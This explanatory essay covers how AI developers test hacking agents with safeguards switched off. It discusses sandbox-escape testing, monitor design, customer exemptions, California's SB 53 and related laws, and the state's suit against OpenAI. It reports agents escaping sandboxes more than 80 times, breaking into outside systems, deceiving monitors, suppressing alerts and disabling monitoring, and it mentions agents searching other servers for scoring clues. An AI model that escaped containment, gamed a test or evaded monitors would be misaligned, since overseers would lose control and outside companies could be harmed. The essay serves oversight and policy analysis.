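Clear limits can also improve a test. ExploitGym measures whether a model can exploit a particular flaw, and an agent doesn't demonstrate that skill by searching another company's servers for clues about the scoring. Anthropic now advises testers to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of telling the model that it has no access. The instruction still applies if the model turns out to have access, as it did in Anthropic's tests. Testers should also check that each exercise has a solution, since an agent facing an impossible one is more likely to look for one outside the test environment.

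When an agent's assignment is to attack a system, a monitor with no information about the exercise would be useless, because everything the agent does looks like an attack. Anthropic's solution is to give the monitor a list of the targets and actions the exercise allows, so it can ignore attacks on the practice machine and flag attacks on anything else. This takes preparation, but the tester needs the same list to write the model's instructions.

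Cost is a more serious objection to full monitoring. A second AI model has to read everything the first one writes, and agents in these tests can write for many hours. OpenAI says it is spending significantly more computing power on monitoring. The company can reasonably check only a sample of low-risk work, such as an agent formatting documents without network access. The case for full monitoring is much stronger when the blocks are off and the agent has been told to attack something, because a single missed run can harm an outside company.

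Developers may also want to know whether a model would try to escape its sandbox. If a monitor stops the attempt early, they have a record of it but don't learn whether it could have succeeded. They can test that separately. Anthropic advises telling the model to try to escape, and to stop and report if it gets out, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.

The need to measure a model therefore justifies turning off the classifiers that block the task, but not leaving the agents unmonitored. A developer can easily do both at once. One setting turned off both the blocking and the record of flags for Anthropic's contractors, and OpenAI's research setup omitted the public product's protections as a group. A developer can prevent this by giving each safeguard its own switch, so that a researcher who turns off the blocking needs a separate decision and a separate reason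 to turn off the monitor.

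## What developers disclose about exemptions, and what the law requires

A company that runs an ordinary website could be harmed if someone steals a model with its cybersecurity blocks off. The company has no contract with the developer and no right to ask who holds such a model, so it depends on what developers choose to publish and what governments make them report.

### Six questions about an exemption

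To judge an exemption, an outsider needs to know that it exists, who qualifies, how many have it, what replaces the missing safeguard, when it ends and what incidents followed. The table covers these points for eight exemptions from earlier sections. A dash means that the sources used in those sections give no answer, although the company may have published one elsewhere.

| Exemption | Known to exist? | Who qualifies? | How many hold it? | What replaces the safeguard? | When does it end? | What incidents followed? |
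|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reduced refusals (Daybreak) | Yes | People and organisations that pass published checks | Only a target: thousands of people, hundreds of teams | Identity checks, sign-in rules, monitoring | — | — |
| OpenAI: zero data retention | Yes | Approved customers | — | Checks on single requests; more for GPT-6 Cyber | — | — |
| Anthropic: Mythos 5 without cybersecurity blocks | Yes | Approved partners | About 40 organisations in April, for the earlier model | 30-day logs and monitoring | — | Some, mostly during tests |
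| Anthropic: zero data retention on Fable | Yes | Eligible customers, for internal business uses | — | Nothing new; classifiers stay on | 31 December 2026 on Amazon's Bedrock | — |
| Anthropic: contractors without biological weapons classifiers | Yes, but only afterwards | Workers at outside firms | About 50,000 people | Vetting by those firms | April 2026 | 62 flagged transcripts, none found concerning |
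| Google: adjustable filters for the Pentagon | From press reports | One customer | One | — | — | — |
| Microsoft: content filters off | Yes | "Managed" customers who apply | — | — | — | — |
| Microsoft: no human review | Yes | Customers who apply and meet its criteria | — | Nothing new; automated checks may continue | — | — |

All eight exemptions pass the first question, but only because the list is limited to known exemptions. The press revealed Google's terms with the Pentagon, and other private contracts may contain similar terms.

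Developers explain how customers get an exemption much better than they explain what happens afterwards. For example, OpenAI tells applicants which sign-in methods they must use, but outsiders also need to know how many approved accounts thieves have taken over. The chance of at least one theft rises with the number of approved accounts, so outsiders who don't know how many there are can't tell whether a theft is unlikely or almost certain.

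The row with the most answers concerns Anthropic's contractors. The public learned the number of people, the dates and the results of a search for misuse only after Anthropic had turned the classifiers back on, so nobody outside the company could have objected during the eleven months they were off.

### Whether internal use meets the public standard

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked developers what safety testing they required before using a new model widely inside the company. OpenAI replied that it required additional safeguards during development for any model that had reached "Critical" capability or that it forecast would do so, and that it had no such models. Answers from the other companies listed (xAI, the Chinese developer Z.ai, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) ranged from no formal requirements for internal use to the same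 effort as for public release.

The institute also asked whether outside safety tests came before or after broad internal use. One company said before, one said after, and one said only some of the tests came first. On internal safeguards, two companies said they restricted access to "helpful-only" models, which comply with nearly any request. One said it logged all internal inputs and outputs for at least 30 days. None chose the options for analysing every internal interaction or monitoring outputs live.

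METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the rule behind OpenAI's answer. A model rated "High" needs strong safeguards before release and security controls during development. Only a model rated "Critical" needs safeguards against severe harm during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face incident, High for cybersecurity. The 2025 rule therefore required OpenAI to develop that model securely, but not to apply the misuse safeguards it would need at release. OpenAI has since rated Astra Critical, so its survey answer is out of date. If the rule is still in force, the stricter requirement now applies inside the company.

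The survey answers also predate the monitoring that OpenAI and Anthropic added after their 2026 incidents. But both companies, along with Google DeepMind and Meta, have weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger levels, according to the institute's latest index, which KQED cites in *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

### What METR could publish

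A survey depends on companies describing themselves accurately. METR's 2026 pilot went further because its staff could test four companies' internal models themselves. Before writing the public report, METR sent each company a private one and asked which non-public facts it could disclose.

The companies had no right to approve that public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments. METR calls this an improvement on earlier arrangements, which required it to submit some evaluations for approval.

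A company could withdraw silently at any point before it approved the use of its private information. All four named companies stayed, but readers cannot know whether a fifth joined, disliked what METR found and left.

Companies could also redact or anonymise private facts about themselves. METR promised to mention a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it admits that this judgement was subjective. It removed some interesting supporting details without marking each one. Readers can therefore trust that METR believes its overall conclusion, but they cannot tell which company had the weakest monitoring.

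METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were hard to defend and mattered little to the main assessment, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies it assesses. These concessions probably helped it get access that no law then guaranteed. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026 and wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose.

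### Three sets of rules on internal use

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later training. Most of its reporting duties apply only to "large" developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million.

The law concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without supervision, or evades control. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they manage such risks. The framework must cover internal use, including the danger that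 a model gets around the company's oversight.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, closely resembles SB 53. In Europe, the AI Act sets binding duties, and a voluntary code of practice explains how developers can meet them. The table's New York and EU columns follow the interpretation in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, January 2026).

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code |
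|---|---|---|---|
| Is internal use covered? | Yes | Yes, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Probably, when a company puts a system into service for its own use |
| What must the company report about it? | Summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk | Summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk | A high-level safety framework; detailed model reports only for models on the market |
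| To whom? | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Office in the Department of Financial Services, in confidence | The EU's AI Office |
| How often? | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | Every three months | Updates to model reports after material changes |
| How soon must it report a serious incident? | 15 days; 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger | Soon after serious incidents, even with unreleased models |
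| Must it report customer exemptions? | No specific duty | No specific duty described | No specific duty described |

Both state laws call for a developer to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines "extensively". If ten engineers try a new model for a week, a hundred then use it for a month, and it later writes most of the company's code, the company decides when its use became extensive. A single review before release works for a product with a launch date, but it may not suit an internal model, which may never have a launch date.

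The European rules depend more on legal interpretation. According to Kwon and Casper, the Act exempts systems that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research, but this probably doesn't cover a model that speeds up commercial development. Under the code, developers of the most capable models should reassess the risk after changes such as access to new tools. The developer decides whether a change is large enough to count, so it could make twenty small changes without reporting any of them as significant.

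The 2026 papers describe California's statute inaccurately in two places. Kwon and Casper describe its internal-use summaries as quarterly, but a developer may choose another reasonable schedule if it informs the state in writing. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, describes all three sets of rules as requiring risk reports on internal use. California requires only a summary of any assessment the developer has made, and the state does not automatically receive the test results behind it.

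Kwon and Casper also found no independent way to verify what companies tell the state. California has since begun to create one. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes two newly signed laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. Neither law appears to require outside checks on developers' internal use, since the governor's advisers were still recommending mandatory oversight in November.

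### How customer exemptions escape the reports

Before a developer releases a new frontier model in California, it must publish a transparency report that includes any "generally applicable" restrictions on the model's use. A developer can comply by publishing the rules that apply to the public without mentioning that a bank or an agency has different ones.

A specialist model may get its own report because the duty also covers a "substantially modified version" of an existing model. OpenAI made GPT-5.6-Cyber by retraining GPT-5.6 Sol, which plausibly counts as a substantial modification. Switching off a classifier doesn't change the model, so Anthropic could argue that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 need only one report between them, even though the classifiers accounted for most of the difference between the two products. Each developer defines a substantial modification in its own framework, so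 a company could choose to count switching off classifiers as one.

SB 53's disclosure rules may not cover contractors and outside testers. Under the law, a developer does not "deploy" a model when it gives it to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate it. Anthropic therefore probably would not have needed a transparency report for the exchanges in which its contractors rated answers with the classifiers off. The summaries developers send to the state cover "internal use", but the statute does not define that term, and a company could plausibly argue that 50,000 people at other firms are not internal.

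Older models can also fall outside the transparency duty, which applies when a developer releases a new or substantially modified model. A company that adds a cybersecurity classifier to its latest model does not have to announce that last year's model still lacks one.

SB 53 deliberately leaves a gap for the US government. It excludes risks from the "lawful activity of the federal government" and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A developer that adjusts its filters for the Pentagon could leave the Pentagon's lawful uses out of its risk assessment. The exclusion would not obviously cover someone who stole the Pentagon's login.

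One provision covers private exemptions indirectly. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If a company announced that its classifiers screened all requests about biological weapons while thousands of customers had an exemption, the attorney general might have a case. A company that said nothing about exemptions would be much harder to pursue.

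The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is no more than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. A company might weigh that fine against the embarrassment of disclosure, but a lawsuit can also make its internal documents public.

### Why California's law did not require a report on Hugging Face

SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that a developer must report.

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
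- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The Hugging Face break-in did not kill or injure anyone and apparently caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so it did not meet the first three definitions. The law also excludes deception, but only in a test "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED described the exclusion more broadly, reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so the exclusion might not cover an agent that deceived OpenAI's monitors during the test. The state would still have to show that the deception revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

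*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, by Pho (2026), reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, considers the omission a mistake.

Failures of customer exemptions are even less likely to qualify as reportable incidents under SB 53. The people who reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview in April used the model without permission, but nothing suggests that they took its weights. If someone stole access to a bank's exempt account and used it to break into ten small companies, the developer would probably not have to report it, because the damage would be far below the catastrophic level.

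Even when an incident must be reported, the report might reveal little about exemptions. SB 53 requires the state's form to include fields for the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use, but not for which safeguards were off or whether the user had special access. The California Office of Emergency Services page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal where developers and the public can file these reports confidentially.

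Starting on 1 January 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor an anonymised annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The individual reports and the summaries of internal risk are exempt from California's public records law. If there are very few critical incidents, the annual summary may contain almost nothing, even if many smaller failures occurred.

The state has started to address the gap. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, reported in September that the governor had told agencies to develop safety rules, two years after he vetoed a tougher bill. His advisers' November report recommends wider incident reporting, independent checks during training and release, and a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, but none of these has been adopted.

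California's choices may spread. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as states with frontier AI laws. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) credits California's SB 53 with inspiring the New York and Illinois laws. Ziosi also argues that California still needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

### California's suit against OpenAI

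On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, according to its first page. Both are much older than SB 53 and do not require 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

The complaint's central allegation is that OpenAI puts safeguards on its public models but "deliberately omits or removes these protections" while it trains models and experiments with them. OpenAI acknowledges that it switched off classifiers for the July tests. The state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight of such tests, broke its own internal policies, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.

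By OpenAI's own account, staff saw several warnings in the weeks before the attack and let the tests continue, which supports part of the state's complaint. But the state still has to prove its allegations that OpenAI's public statements were deceptive and that its testing amounts to a public nuisance.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint's opening does not explain how serious these cases were. Some may have been brief escapes with no damage, while in others the agents allegedly reached code databases, public information websites and foreign government health databases. Even so, the number is the kind of fact the disclosure test requires, and it became public through a state investigation.

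According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Bonta also alleged that OpenAI had disclosed in October that agents working inside the company were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If so, a company could report that it monitors all internal use and still have gaps that an agent created. A useful disclosure would also include how often the monitors stopped working.

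California and OpenAI disagree about how open the company has been. The state accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as an accusation of stonewalling. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the attorney general's office. Both accounts could be partly true, because a company can publish a lot about one incident and withhold the list of the others.

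Pusateri also objected that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Anthropic's similar incidents support his claim that the problem is common, but they don't show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate.

Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to make changes and give up any profits from the practices. An order to keep the public safeguards on in every test would prevent OpenAI from measuring its models' abilities, while an order requiring isolation and live monitoring would have little effect on that research.

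### What to publish and what to report in confidence

Developers have good reasons to keep some facts about exemptions secret. Thieves could use a list of organisations with unrestricted models to choose whose logins to steal. If a developer published the exact pattern of requests that triggers an alert, attackers could stop just short of it. Customers may also want privacy. A bank, for example, may not want rivals to know about its security projects.

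These reasons apply to names, thresholds and unrepaired flaws, but much less to totals. An attacker who learns that 3,000 accounts have reduced refusals still doesn't know which ones to attack. OpenAI already discloses that the programme exists, what it requires for entry and which models it covers, and some customers' names are public too.

Totals can still reveal who is exempt when the numbers are small. If a developer reports one exempt customer in nuclear physics, specialists may guess which laboratory it is. The developer could instead report "fewer than ten" or combine several fields. Statistical agencies use similar methods to protect people in small groups.

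Maheshwari and colleagues propose a single report on internal use that would satisfy the Californian, New York and European rules. Developers would write it whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and would argue that this use is safe. Most of the report could appear in a public summary, while details about threats from company insiders would go mainly to regulators.

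The same split would work for customer exemptions. The entries below are invented.

| Subject | Public report | Confidential report to a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Holders | About 3,000 accounts with reduced refusals | Exact numbers by model and field |
| Replacement safeguards | Identity checks, physical keys, 30-day logs | Alert thresholds and known weaknesses |
| End dates | Approvals last 12 months; 4% are overdue for review | Which accounts are overdue, and why |
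| Stolen accounts | Three found in the past year | Whose accounts, and how the thieves got in |
| Speed of detection | Half found within two days | A timeline of each case |
| Review | Someone or something reviews 60% of exempt traffic | Which customers' traffic nobody reviews |

An outsider could calculate from the public column, without learning any customer's name, that thieves took over at least 1 account in 1,000 that year. If the number of accounts doubled and the thefts rose tenfold, the developer would have to explain why its controls were failing.

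The number of thefts would be misleading without the figures on review. Suppose another developer also had three thefts but only a 10% chance of noticing each one. It would report none about 73% of the time (0.9³), and its programme would then look safer than the one that found all three. Zero data retention would make this problem worse.

Confidential reports also have weaknesses. A regulator that holds a list of every exempt customer becomes an attractive target, so it should collect only what it will use. SB 53 already requires the state to restrict reports on internal use to staff who need them. To check companies' descriptions rather than just store them, the regulator also needs people who can tell a good safeguard from a bad one, and enough access to verify a sample of what companies tell it.

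California's rules for published safety documents offer a model for handling details about exemptions that developers keep secret. A developer may remove trade secrets or material that would endanger security, but it must keep the full version for five years and, where it safely can, describe what it removed and why. If the same rule applied to exemptions, readers would at least know that a developer had withheld the number of government exemptions, instead of assuming there were none.

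Voluntary disclosure tends to put companies at a disadvantage, because it gives critics, competitors and lawyers material that silent companies withhold. KQED noted in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed containment failures, and that silence from the others did not prove they had none. A law requiring all large developers to report the same figures would reduce that disadvantage and let outsiders compare programmes that they can now judge only one at a time.
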